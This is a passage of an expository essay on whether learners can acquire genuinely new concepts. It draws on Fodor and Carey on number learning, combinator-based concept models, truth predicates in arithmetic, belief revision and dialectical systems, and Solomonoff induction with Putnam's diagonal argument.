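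Rey compares this with a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. Something is "grue" if people first observe it before some future date and it is green, or if they do not and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence does not explain why people expect emeralds first observed after that date to be green. Rey thinks Carey similarly needs to explain why children choose the ordinary numbers.

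Carey replies that the child only needs to notice that a set of three has one more object than a set of two, and that a set of two has one more than a set of one. The system for small sets can already do this. The child does not need the concept of a successor, the operation that leads from each number to the next without end. The child then infers that when a set grows by one object, the count will end one word later. Carey grants that the evidence does not justify this inference, but says that the two structures the child is matching leave few alternatives to consider.

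Experiments with a parrot gave Carey's view some support. Irene Pepperberg had trained Alex, an African grey parrot, for over thirty years and taught him to use "one" to "six" for sets of those sizes. She then taught him names for the printed numerals 7 and 8, and that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 bigger than 7. She did not tell him which set sizes the new words described. The first time someone showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he said "seven". For eight, he first said "seven" and immediately corrected himself. When asked to pick out sets of seven or eight by colour, he was right 11 times out of 12.

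Alex could not have tested a hypothesis about "seven" and "eight" by matching the words to sets, because nobody had paired them for him. He might still have combined concepts he already had. Carey admits that nobody knows how he represented the numbers up to six, and if he had an exact concept of "one more", he could have used it for seven and eight. The result comes from one animal, and it is stronger evidence against the premise that learning always consists of confirming hypotheses than it is for a gain in expressive power.

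A 2012 computer model by Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman shows what Rey's side would need. The program started with the concepts of sets with one, two, three and four members, the order of the number words and a powerful logic. From sets paired with words, it learned "one" to "four" and then a general procedure. If a set has one member, the procedure gives "one". Otherwise it removes one member, works out the word for the remaining set and gives the next word in the list.

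The program went through stages much like a child's, but it never gained expressive power, because its initial concepts could already define every number up to ten. It considered more than 11,000 hypotheses built from only 15 basic concepts. Carey doubts that children search this way, and points out that the program would have many more hypotheses to consider if it had everything else a child knows. But she accepts that children could in principle define the numbers by combining basic concepts if they had enough logic, and she says she would withdraw her claim about expressive power if that turned out to be so. In 2014 psychologists knew little about the logic available to infants and toddlers.

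The child could perhaps define "seven" as the size of any set on which her count ends at "seven". But she learned the list of number words from other people rather than having it innately. If she could not have defined seven without the list, her new expressive power came partly from outside, much as the weather program in Oslo gets its line from the weather.

### Acquiring a symbol without testing a hypothesis

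Carey also describes learners that acquire a new symbol with much less effort. Indigo buntings migrate by the stars, but the star nearest to north changes over thousands of years, so the birds could not simply have evolved to recognize the right one. Instead, young birds watch the sky and store the star pattern it rotates around. When Stephen Emlen made the sky in a planetarium rotate around a different point, the birds later navigated by that point. They acquired a symbol for north without choosing among hypotheses about it or defining it using other concepts.

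Carey thinks something similar happens when a person first sees a kangaroo. The person stores a symbol for "the same kind as that animal", along with a record of what the animal looks like. No earlier concept defines the new symbol, yet the person can now think about kangaroos, which Carey treats as an increase in expressive power. Fodor could accept these facts and deny that either case is learning, since he allowed that people can acquire concepts without learning them, through imprinting and similar processes. That reply would preserve his conclusion about learning but leave open whether a learner can end up with a richer vocabulary.

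Margolis and Laurence have tried to show how experience could give a child a primitive concept. They began with Fodor's own theory that a mental symbol means "dog" because dogs cause it to occur in the right way. The child therefore needs a mechanism that keeps the symbol connected to dogs. She begins with a symbol that has no meaning and gradually learns how dogs look, sound and move. She also assumes that dogs share a hidden nature that causes these features, so she does not apply the symbol to everything that merely looks like a dog. She never has to state a hypothesis that contains the concept.

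Cain accepts that someone could learn a primitive concept this way but doubts that children do. A glass of milk is mostly water and also something a mammal produced to feed its young. A liquid that reptiles made in a laboratory might have the same chemistry without being milk. If a child points at the glass and thinks "that kind of stuff", nothing in her experience determines whether its hidden nature is its chemistry or its origin. Cain concludes that she would need several specific ideas of a hidden nature and some way of choosing among them. A robot that gave a new label to everything resembling an object it had just seen would face the same difficulty, since the object belongs to many kinds.

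When people infer one belief from another, the content of the first helps explain why they arrive at the second. In *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2011) suggests that Carey avoids Fodor's conclusion by rejecting the assumption that psychology can explain concept acquisition only in this way. A child might connect the "three" in her counting list with her stored model of three objects simply because both have the same label. She would then gain new content without inferring it from old content.

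This is close to Fodor's 2008 view that psychology explains part of how a learner acquires a concept and neurology explains the rest. Carey and Fodor disagree mainly over whether a process that isn't an inference can count as learning. Carey thinks it can, if it responds to relevant information by changing what the learner represents. The buntings' process does this, but swallowing a pill that produced a concept would not.

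Mark Wilson, in a review of *LOT 2*, objects to another assumption of Fodor's, that the basic symbols of thought always keep the same meaning. Programmers often take a routine written for calculating the path of a cannonball and use it to calculate the sag of a rope. The calculation is unchanged, but the routine's variables no longer stand for anything about cannonballs. Wilson thinks brains do much the same when they use route-finding routines to do abstract mathematics. If he is right, a learner with a fixed stock of symbols could still acquire new concepts by using those symbols in a new context.

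### Two kinds of expressive power

Rey proposed a compromise in which concepts could be both innate and learned. He distinguished a mind's semantic expressive power, which is what it could define from its innate concepts and logic, from its functioning psychological expressive power, which is what it can think with at a given time. He accepted that learning increases the second but thought it left the first unchanged.

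Carey answers that what a child could define depends on the concepts and logic the child can actually use. She considers it empty to say that children possess every concept they could ever come to use, since nobody denies that they have the potential to use them.

Sourabh Niyogi, one of the symposium's organisers, thought the choice of measure was arbitrary. In the symposium's abstracts, *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi, Snedeker and colleagues, 2005), he describes a learner that moves from one theory of the world to another, each of which makes a set of concepts available. Learning can add many concepts if one counts only those available under the learner's current theory, but it never adds any if one counts those available under every theory the learner could reach. This is the same choice as whether to judge a program by its whole code or by its current theory.

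The choice is not quite arbitrary, however, because one can also judge expressive power by what a learner's present vocabulary can define. By that measure, the program that adds multiplication gains something it could not define before. Rey's claim that learning leaves semantic expressive power unchanged is therefore right only if the initial vocabulary was already rich enough. Neither Rey nor Carey has settled the empirical question of whether a child's initial vocabulary is rich enough to define the whole numbers.

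### Building concepts from two combinators

Piantadosi later tried to do without built-in concepts of number and logic. In *The Computational Origin of Representation* (2021), he used combinators, symbols that do nothing except rearrange whatever comes after them. Two are enough:

K x y = x

S x y z = x z (y z)

K keeps the first of two items and drops the second. S gives its third item to each of the first two, then applies the first result to the second. Neither is defined in terms of truth or numbers, but combinations of S and K can carry out every computation that a program can.

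For example, one can use K for "true" and S K for "false". "True" then selects the first of two items. "False" selects the second, because the rules give

S K x y = K y (x y) = y

The expression p q p now behaves as "p and q". If p is true, it selects q, so the answer is the value of q. If p is false, it selects the last item, p itself, so the answer is false. The system has the logical operation "and" although nobody gave it a symbol that meant "and".

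Piantadosi's learner receives a few facts about unfamiliar symbols, such as what "and" gives for particular inputs. It searches for combinations of S and K that satisfy all the facts, then uses those combinations to predict facts it has not seen. He reports that it learned representations of logic, numbers, family trees and dominance hierarchies, among other things.

By Fodor's standards, his main point still holds for this model. The learner tests hypotheses, and every hypothesis is built from two symbols it had from the start, S and K, so its semantic expressive power never increases. But the model greatly weakens the claim that most everyday concepts are innate, because the learner starts with logic and arithmetic only in the sense that a processor's instruction set contains the programs it can run.

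Fodor would also have disputed that the learner had acquired concepts of anything in particular. A structure of four items in a cycle could represent the seasons or the points of the compass. Piantadosi holds that a symbol gets its content from its role among other symbols, whereas Fodor thought it also needed a causal connection with the world. The role may be enough for concepts of logic and number, but to acquire the concept of a dog, the learner would probably need something like the mechanism that Margolis and Laurence describe.

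### Adding a concept of truth

No combination of S and K can decide which sentences of arithmetic are true, because the set of true sentences is not computable. The set also cannot be defined in arithmetic. Once every sentence has a code number, formulas of arithmetic can express many facts about sentences of arithmetic, including which of them follow from given axioms. Suppose a formula True(x) in the vocabulary of arithmetic held of exactly the codes of the true sentences. Gödel's method would then produce a sentence L that is true if and only if True does not hold of L's code. But by assumption, True holds of that code if and only if L is true, which is a contradiction. Alfred Tarski published this result, now called the undefinability of truth, in the 1930s.

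A program that reasons in Peano arithmetic can nevertheless add a new symbol T for truth, with axioms for how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts. In these axioms, A and B are any sentences of the old vocabulary:

- T holds of an equation exactly when its two sides have the same value.
- T holds of "not A" exactly when it does not hold of A.
- T holds of "A and B" exactly when it holds of both A and B.
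- T holds of "for every x, A(x)" exactly when it holds of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on.

The program now has a concept that no formula in its old vocabulary expresses. Whether it can also prove anything new about numbers depends on induction, the rule that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Peano arithmetic has an induction axiom for each formula in its vocabulary. If the program also adopts induction for formulas that contain T, it can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent:

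1. Every axiom of Peano arithmetic is true. The difficult case is the infinite list of induction axioms. Suppose that T holds of A(0), and holds of A(n + 1) whenever it holds of A(n). Since "T holds of A(n)" is a formula about n, induction for that formula shows that T holds of A(n) for every n. The induction axiom for A is therefore true.
2. Each rule of inference leads from true sentences only to true sentences.
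3. By induction on the number of lines in a proof, every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true.
4. "0 = 1" is not true, so Peano arithmetic does not prove it and is consistent.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the program has gained a new theorem in its old vocabulary. Adding multiplication to Presburger arithmetic did not produce any new theorems of this kind.

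Without induction for formulas that contain T, the same truth axioms give a conservative extension, as Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan proved in 1981. The program can still show that any particular axiom is true and follow any particular proof line by line, but it cannot conclude that every theorem is true. In 2017 Bartosz Wcisło and Mateusz Łełyk showed that adding induction for only the simplest formulas containing T, those that refer only to numbers up to some bound, is enough for the consistency proof.

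The new theorem therefore requires both the concept and a rule for reasoning with it. If a program stores induction as a list of axioms for its old vocabulary, it needs new induction axioms as well as the axioms for T. If it stores induction as a rule for any formula it can currently write, it needs only T and its axioms. It can then apply its existing rule to the new predicate, without anyone having to add the consistency of its old theory as an assumption.

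These results count against the premise that a learner can acquire a new concept only by combining old ones. The axioms give T a role, much as the counting list first gave "seven" its place among the number words, and no condition the program could already express is equivalent to T. But the results do not explain how a learner would arrive at the axioms, and the logicians who wrote them already understood truth.

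Rey's objection is also partly right. For the ordinary numbers, the axioms allow only one set of true sentences, since the truth of every sentence depends on the equations from which it is built. But Peano arithmetic also has unintended interpretations, which contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. The logician Evert Beth proved in 1953 that if axioms fix the meaning of a new symbol in every interpretation of the old vocabulary, then some formula in the old vocabulary already defines that symbol. Since no formula defines truth, the axioms must leave the meaning of T open in some of those interpretations. The same is true of multiplication when a program adds it to Presburger arithmetic. A learner that acquires an undefinable concept from axioms of this kind can use it and prove things with it, but the axioms alone will not rule out every other meaning of the symbol.

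## Whether a system that revises its beliefs can stay consistent and end somewhere new

A program that adds a truth predicate or a consistency statement only adds to its theory, whereas people also give up beliefs. A program that gives up beliefs too may escape Gödel's theorem, because the sentences it keeps forever need not form a computably enumerable set. Belief revision is the study of how to change a set of beliefs in response to new information, a contradiction or a counterexample. Its standard theory describes what a good revision should achieve. Logicians working on trial and error have instead described programs that revise their beliefs step by step, and have asked which beliefs the programs end up with.

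### The standard theory of belief revision

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision in 1985, and it is usually called AGM after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. The agent can change this set in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence and whatever then follows. Contraction gives up a sentence. Revision accepts a sentence that may conflict with the old beliefs. To accept P, the agent first gives up not-P by contraction and then adds P by expansion.

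Suppose a woman believes that the library opens every weekday and that today is a weekday, and therefore that the library is open. When she finds it shut, she also has to give up at least one of the first two beliefs, because together they imply the third. Logic does not determine which. AGM settles the choice with an ordering called epistemic entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. *Trial and Error Mathematics* (Amidei, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) quotes a passage in which Gärdenfors and Makinson connect entrenchment with explanatory power instead of probability. A law is usually more entrenched than an accidental generalisation, because a theory that loses a law can explain less.

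*Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (Klumpp and Ribeiro, 2024) lists the eight conditions that AGM places on contraction, the removal of a sentence from an agent's beliefs. The result must be a belief set and must contain nothing that the agent did not believe before. If the agent did not believe the sentence, nothing changes. The success condition requires that the sentence be gone afterwards unless it is a logical truth. Adding the sentence back must restore everything that was lost. Contracting by logically equivalent sentences must give the same result, and two further conditions govern the contraction of "P and Q".

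Revision stays consistent because of the success postulate, under which contraction removes any sentence that is not a logical truth. If P is consistent, then not-P is not a logical truth, so contraction removes it before P is added. If adding P then produced a contradiction, the contracted set would have to imply not-P. Because that set contains all its consequences, it would still contain not-P, which the agent has just removed. An AGM agent therefore never contradicts itself, as long as each sentence it accepts is consistent on its own.

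Even with this guarantee, an AGM agent does not move far beyond where it began. All its beliefs are sentences in one fixed language, so revision cannot give it a new concept. Contraction only removes beliefs, so everything in the revised set follows from the old beliefs and the new sentence, and any novelty comes from the input.

AGM also assumes that an agent revising by P can tell whether its beliefs imply not-P. If the beliefs include enough arithmetic, no program can always do this, because the set of theorems of such a theory is not computable. Andrews and San Mauro (2025) point out in *Comparing Dialectical Systems* that AGM treats this check as a single step.

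Simpler logics help only partly. Klumpp and Ribeiro studied a broad class of logics in which a program can tell whether two sentences are equivalent, including linear temporal logic, which engineers use to state how software should behave over time. They proved that for any belief set with infinitely many inequivalent sentences, some contraction functions that meet all eight conditions are uncomputable, because there are uncountably many such functions but only countably many programs. They also constructed an infinite class of such functions that are computable for linear temporal logic.

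### Computing by trial and error

In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold each described a form of computation in which a program may change its answer to a question, but only finitely many times, and its last answer is taken as the result. Sets that a program can decide in this way are called limit computable.

The halting problem is limit computable, although no ordinary program can decide it. A trial-and-error method first outputs "no", then runs the program in question and changes the output to "yes" if that program halts. The output changes at most once and is always right in the end. However, while it is still "no", there is no general way to know whether it will change.

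Robert Jeroslow applied this idea to theories in 1975, in what he called experimental logics. *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (Kåsa, 2017) describes a simple model in which reasoners delete axioms, add others or even change their modes of reasoning. A sentence is provable in the long run if it stays provable from some point on. In 1974, Roberto Magari had described a more specific procedure, which he called a dialectical system. He intended it as a model of a mathematician, or a whole mathematical community, developing a theory by trial and error.

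### Running a dialectical system by hand

A dialectical system starts with an infinite list of "arguments", statements it may adopt as axioms, which a program generates in a fixed order. A second procedure derives the consequences of any finite set of arguments, adding more consequences at each stage. If a set is contradictory, the procedure will eventually derive a contradiction. But no stage proves that a set is consistent, since a contradiction might still appear later. Newer versions add a replacement rule that gives every argument a substitute, and following these substitutes never leads back to an earlier argument.

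The system keeps a row of positions. At each step it looks at the consequences found so far:

1. If it has found no problem with the arguments in the row, it adds the next argument on the list.
2. If it has found a problem, it takes the shortest initial part of the row that produces the problem and clears everything after it. It then deals with the last argument in that part. If the problem is a contradiction, it removes the argument and leaves a blank. If the problem is a counterexample, it puts the substitute in the argument's place.

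The example of a counterexample that Andrews and San Mauro give is the number 2, which refutes the claim that all primes are odd. Suppose a system's list begins with these five arguments:

- A: Every prime number is odd.
- B: 6 is the product of two primes.
- C: Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).
- D: Some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes.
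- A′: Every prime number greater than 2 is odd.

The replacement rule gives A′ as the substitute for A. One possible run is as follows.

| Step | Problem found | Row after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | none | A, B |
| 3 | A and B contradict each other, because a product of odd numbers is odd | A, blank |
| 4 | none | A, blank, C |
| 5 | 2 is a counterexample to A | A′ |
| 6 | none | A′, B |
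| 7 | none | A′, B, C |
| 8 | none | A′, B, C, D |
| 9 | C and D contradict each other | A′, B, C, blank |
| 10 | none | A′, B, C, blank, A′ |

The system rejects B at step 3 because of A, which is false, and accepts B again once A has been removed. After step 4 the row is inconsistent, since 4 is not the sum of two odd primes, but the system has not yet derived this. A′ appears twice at the end, which is harmless. The system could also accept D again, but only if it found a counterexample to C.

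### What the system believes in the end

The limiting belief set consists of the arguments that eventually occupy a position permanently. If the system only removes arguments and its background logic is consistent, every position settles. Once the earlier positions have stopped changing, the system can remove an argument at most once more, because nothing would bring it back. It can therefore remove the first argument at most once, the second at most twice, and the third at most four times, with the limit doubling at each position.

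A position may never settle, because each replacement can meet its own counterexample. Every later position then keeps changing too. In that case only finitely many arguments settle, and Andrews and San Mauro show that their consequences form a computably enumerable set, which a formal system could also produce. No program can determine, for every such system, whether all its positions will settle.

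If every position settles, the limiting belief set is consistent. A contradiction needs only finitely many arguments, and if all of them were final beliefs, they would eventually be in the row together. The system would then derive the contradiction and remove one of them, so that one would not have been final. The limiting set also contains every argument that follows from it. Suppose some final beliefs imply X, but the system rejected X because it caused a problem together with earlier final beliefs. The final beliefs would then cause the same problem without X, which is impossible for the same reason. A system can therefore be inconsistent many times along the way and still end with consistent beliefs.

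Andrews and San Mauro use this procedure to carry out an AGM-style revision without the impossible check. The old beliefs become the list of arguments, with the most entrenched first, and the new sentence becomes a permanent premise. The system removes old beliefs as they turn out to conflict with the premise, and those that remain are consistent with it. The method also works for an endless sequence of new truths from outside, if a program can list them. Unlike AGM revision, which happens in a single step, this process may never finish.

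No limiting belief set is harder to decide than the halting problem. Andrews and San Mauro report an earlier theorem that the Turing degrees of limiting belief sets are exactly those of the computably enumerable sets. Two sets have the same Turing degree if a program that could look up the members of either one could decide the other. Each limiting belief set is therefore exactly as hard to decide as some set that a program can list, even when no program can list the belief set itself.

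### Removing an argument and replacing it

Magari's systems only remove arguments. Later logicians defined replacement-only systems, which always replace a rejected argument with another, and mixed systems, which can do either, as in the run above. Replacement-only systems can reach every limiting belief set that removal-only systems can, because they can imitate a removal by replacing the rejected argument with a logical truth, which adds nothing. They can also reach other sets, because a position can go through any finite number of substitutes before it settles. In a removal-only system, one can calculate in advance how many times each argument could be removed, and this limits the sets the system can reach.

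Amidei and colleagues left open whether mixed systems can do more than replacement-only ones. Andrews and San Mauro proved that they can, with a diagonal argument that builds a mixed system whose final beliefs differ from those of every replacement-only rival. For a single rival, the construction uses three arguments X, Y and Z, in that order, with Z as the mixed system's substitute for X. It waits to see what the rival would substitute for X:

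- If the rival would substitute Y, the mixed system derives a counterexample to X. Z then moves ahead of Y in the mixed system's row, while a rival that gives up X has Y ahead of Z.
- If the rival would substitute Z, the mixed system derives a contradiction from X and leaves a blank. Y stays ahead of Z in its row, while a rival that gives up X has Z ahead of Y.

If the rival would substitute something else, a counterexample to X again puts Y and Z in opposite orders in the two systems' rows. The construction then makes Y and Z incompatible, so the mixed system removes whichever is later in its own row. To match it, the rival must reject the same argument, which is earlier in the rival's row. If it does, the mixed system derives a contradiction from the argument it kept and removes it, and the argument it first rejected returns. The rival cannot restore that argument without giving up something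 the mixed system still believes. To handle all rivals at once, the construction gives each one its own three arguments and a place in a priority order.

Andrews and San Mauro conclude that contradictions and counterexamples play complementary roles in reasoning. This may be true of mathematicians, but the proof is weak evidence for it. The mixed system's consequences were designed to defeat the other systems, and the theorem does not show whether mixed systems reach truer or more useful beliefs. The ranking also changes when the systems must follow classical logic.

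### Completions of arithmetic

A completion of a theory is a consistent extension that contains, for every sentence S, either S or not-S. Amidei and colleagues proved that a dialectical system of any of the three kinds ends with a completion if it follows the classical rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if", and all its positions settle. Such a system can't reject both S and not-S for contradicting beliefs that have already settled. Since either S or not-S must hold, beliefs that contradicted both would be contradictory by themselves, but settled beliefs are consistent.

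For example, a removal-only system might start with every sentence of arithmetic on its list and derive consequences using the axioms of Peano arithmetic. It keeps a sentence unless that sentence contradicts the axioms together with the sentences kept before it. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the system ends with a completion of it.

No computable list of axioms generates this completion, because Gödel's first theorem rules out a consistent and complete formal system containing Peano arithmetic. Salehi and Seraji (2015) emphasise in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* that the theorem holds only if a program can list the theory, since some definable theories that fail this condition are complete. Lucas was therefore wrong to think that Gödel's theorem must apply to a machine that adopts guesses and drops those that lead to contradictions. Unlike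 a progression of theories, such a machine also doesn't need anyone to choose a path for it.

Under classical logic, mixed systems can reach only the completions that removal-only systems reach. In Amidei and colleagues' version, the mark for a counterexample is itself a sentence, so the system eventually accepts that sentence's negation. After that, any counterexample also produces a contradiction, and the system removes arguments instead of replacing them. Replacement-only systems avoid this because they replace an argument when it produces a contradiction.

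Amidei and colleagues also constructed a replacement-only system whose completion of Peano arithmetic no removal-only system can reach. For each set V that a removal-only system could end with, they reserve positions for two sentences, y and x, that earlier beliefs do not settle. While the current guess at V includes x, they add the axiom "not both y and x", and the system drops x. If the guess changes to exclude x, they add "not y", so the system replaces y with a new unsettled sentence and x returns. The guess about x changes only finitely often, so the system ends up disagreeing with V about x. Removal alone would not be enough, because y needs a new substitute each time x returns. If the substitute for a sentence is always its negation, replacement achieves nothing more than removal, because the earlier beliefs already imply the negation.

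### Why every such completion contains a falsehood

Suppose that D had come before C in the example, that Goldbach's conjecture is true, and that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. D would then never lead to a contradiction with the axioms, so the system would keep D forever and reject C, unless an earlier sentence on the list ruled D out. It would believe of each even number greater than 2 that it is the sum of two primes, and also that some even number greater than 2 is not. These beliefs would not lead to a contradiction, because a proof can use only finitely many of them.

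Every ordering of the list leads to some mistake of this kind. Jeroslow proved in 1975 that any consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and has a limit computable set of theorems lacks some true sentence of the form "every number passes this mechanical test". A completion that lacks this sentence contains its negation, which is the false claim that some number fails the test.

One way to prove this is to suppose that such a theory T contains every true sentence of this form. T would then prove, for every program, whether it halts. For each limit-computable set, T would also have a formula that it could prove true of every number in the set and false of every other number. Let S be the set of code numbers of formulas that T does not prove true of their own codes. Because T's theorems are limit computable, S is too, so T has such a formula ψ for S. If T proves that ψ is true of its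 own code, that code is not in S, so T also proves that ψ is false of it and is inconsistent. If T does not prove that ψ is true of its own code, the code is in S, so T does prove it. Either way there is a contradiction. Salehi and Seraji note that Petr Hájek extended the result in 1977 to theories of greater complexity, which must also lack some truths, though the missing truths may all be more complex.

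Trial and error can lead to a consistent theory that answers every question in arithmetic, but some of its answers will be wrong. When the axioms do not settle a sentence, the system's final belief about it depends on the order in which it considers sentences, not on evidence. Two systems with the same axioms but different orders can end with opposite beliefs and still each be consistent. Logical induction assigns probabilities to such sentences instead.

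### How much the system was given at the start

The program completely determines the completion it approaches, although no program can list that completion. The system never holds the whole completion. The row always has finitely many arguments, so the current theory is an ordinary formal system with unprovable sentences of its own, and only the infinite limit is beyond every formal system.

A program also can't always certify that a belief is permanent. If it could do so correctly for every sentence in the completion, it could list the completion by printing each sentence as it certified it, which no program can do. For a removal-only system, we can calculate that the third argument will be removed at most four times, but not when the last removal will happen. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) calls limit-computable probabilities "wholly unsatisfying" for a similar reason, which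 is that nothing guarantees they converge reasonably fast. Scientists routinely apply results about infinitely large samples to finite data, but sensible ones do so only if convergence is reasonably fast.

The system's proposals are also fixed before it runs. Amidei and colleagues compare a dialectical system to a debate in which one side always proposes and the other always attacks, and note that both strategies are completely determined at the beginning. When the system in the example replaced A with A′, it took A′ from its existing list, using a rule that somebody had written.

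They contrast this with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics, which inspired Magari. In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary class debates Euler's conjecture about the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a polyhedron. When someone presents a solid as a counterexample, others may redefine "polyhedron" to exclude it. A dialectical system can restrict a claim about primes, but it has no step that changes what "prime" means.

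A designer could allow for new concepts by including spare symbols in the language of the list. If the list contained every sentence with a spare symbol T, it would include the axioms that make T a truth predicate, even though no one had selected them. But the system would keep those axioms only if they were consistent with everything it had already accepted. If "T holds of nothing" came first on the list, the system would accept it and then have to reject the truth axioms.

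## Whether the set of possible hypotheses is fixed in advance

A Bayesian learner gives every hypothesis on its list a weight and changes the weights as data arrive, whereas a dialectical system accepts or rejects statements outright. A good hypothesis can therefore start with a small weight and end up with the largest, but only if it is on the list.

### Moving weight among hypotheses

The weights are positive numbers that add up to one. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to that observation. It then rescales the weights so they add up to one again.

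Suppose a learner watching coin tosses considers two hypotheses, a fair coin with weight 0.9 and a two-headed coin with weight 0.1. After six heads in a row, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability of that result under the hypothesis. This gives 0.9 × 1/64, or about 0.014, for the fair coin and 0.1 × 1, or 0.1, for the two-headed coin. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.12 and 0.88.

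If the tosses instead alternate between heads and tails, the first tail reduces the two-headed coin's weight to zero. From then on, the learner gives heads a probability of one half, however long the pattern lasts. The list did not include the hypothesis that the outcomes alternate, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Updating multiplies each weight, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero, so this kind of learner can only select from the hypotheses somebody listed.

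### A mixture of all computable hypotheses

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of description length, proposed a list with every computable hypothesis on it. The data are a sequence of 0s and 1s, and each hypothesis is a program that calculates the probability of any finite sequence. Since a program is a finite text, one can number the hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and give them positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ that add up to one. Solomonoff favoured shorter programs. The learner's own probability for a sequence x is the weighted average

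ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a simple proof that this mixture does almost as well as any hypothesis in it. If a predictor gives probability p to the bit that actually comes next, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits. Certainty in the right answer therefore costs nothing, and a probability of one half costs one bit. Over a whole sequence x, the mixture's loss adds up to log₂(1/ξ(x)). No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for each i. Taking logarithms gives

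loss of ξ − loss of μᵢ ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ)

This difference is called regret, and the bound holds for every sequence of any length. If a hypothesis has weight 1/1024, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that hypothesis's loss by more than ten bits, even after a billion observations. If one of the hypotheses correctly describes how the data arise, the mixture's predictions converge to the correct probabilities with probability one.

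The list seems complete. Nature might not follow a computable rule, as the statistician Mark Schervish pointed out. But people can presumably design only computable prediction methods, and the mixture predicts nearly as well as each of them on every sequence. However, no program can calculate the mixture.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no computable method of prediction can succeed on every computable sequence. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to construct a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's version of the argument, for any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence on which the predictor fails. At each step, the program runs the predictor on the bits so far and chooses a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. At least one of the two bits always qualifies. The resulting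 sequence is computable, because a program generates it, and that program could predict it perfectly. But the original predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step.

For example, if s of the first n bits were 1s, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bit a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. Suppose the program chooses 0 whenever the two outcomes are equally likely.

| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Bit chosen | Loss in bits |
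|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

The sequence alternates forever. After ten bits, Laplace's rule has lost about 11.4 bits, more than the 10 lost by giving each outcome a probability of one half. The rule "alternate, starting with 0" has lost nothing. Laplace's rule is a Bayesian mixture of coins with every possible bias, and each coin's tosses are independent of one another.

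Adding the missing hypothesis closes this gap. Suppose a new learner gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to "alternate". By the regret bound, it loses at most one bit in total on the alternating sequence. But the new learner is also computable, so the same procedure works against it. The learner gives a first bit of 0 a probability of 3/4, so the program chooses 1, which refutes "alternate" and leaves only Laplace's rule. The program then continues with 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so the full sequence is "1, 0, and then alternate from 0". If this hypothesis were added as well, the procedure would produce another sequence that the larger learner predicts badly.

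A learner could automate the process by repeatedly computing the sequence that defeats it and adding a hypothesis that predicts that sequence. Each addition would be a pattern it had been unable to learn. But the learner and its procedure for adding hypotheses together form a computable predictor, so some computable sequence defeats that predictor too. Lucas's machine with a "Goedelizing operator" has the same limitation. Just as a sentence is unprovable only relative to a particular system, a computable sequence is unpredictable only relative to a particular predictor, because for every computable sequence there is a program that predicts it.

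### How much a predictor must already contain

Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that a program can generate a sequence that defeats a predictor by running the predictor and reversing its answers. The shortest program for the sequence is therefore longer than the shortest program for the predictor by at most a constant. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

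Such predictors exist, and Legg describes one that is only slightly more complex than n. It runs all programs of up to n bits and predicts with those that agree with the data. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify them all, so the predictor contains the number of programs that never stop. That number takes about n bits to write down, and someone has to supply it because the predictor cannot work it out from the data.

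A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. One that looks for repetition will eventually predict any pattern that repeats, even if a single cycle is a million random digits long. Here the complexity comes from the data. Legg's theorem limits the range of patterns a learner is guaranteed to learn, not the amount of content it can take in.

Legg also shows that this kind of power is hard to verify. A proof that a certain predictor can learn every sequence up to some high complexity would also prove that the predictor itself has about that complexity. By Chaitin's theorem, no sound formal system can prove that a predictor's complexity exceeds a fairly modest limit. A program that rewrote itself into a much more general predictor might therefore be unable to prove that it had done so.

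### The Solomonoff-Levin repair

Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable because no program can list exactly those programs that always give an answer. If one could, another program could take the nth program on the list, run it on the number n and add one to the result. This new program would always give an answer, so it should be on the list, but it would differ from every program there.

Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's ideas rigorous around 1970, avoided the problem by also admitting programs that may stop producing output. For example, if a machine reads random bits and writes output that it cannot erase, the probability of a sequence x is the chance that the output begins with x. If the machine always writes a 0 first, and half the time then writes nothing more, the sequence 0 has probability 1, but 00 and 01 together have probability only 1/2. The remaining 1/2 is the probability that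 the output ends after the first 0. Mathematicians call such an assignment of probabilities a semi-measure.

A program can list all these machines. It can also approximate each of their probabilities from below, because running a machine for longer can only reveal more inputs that lead to x. A program can approximate the mixture of all the semi-measures in the same way, so this mixture, unlike the earlier one, is itself on the list.

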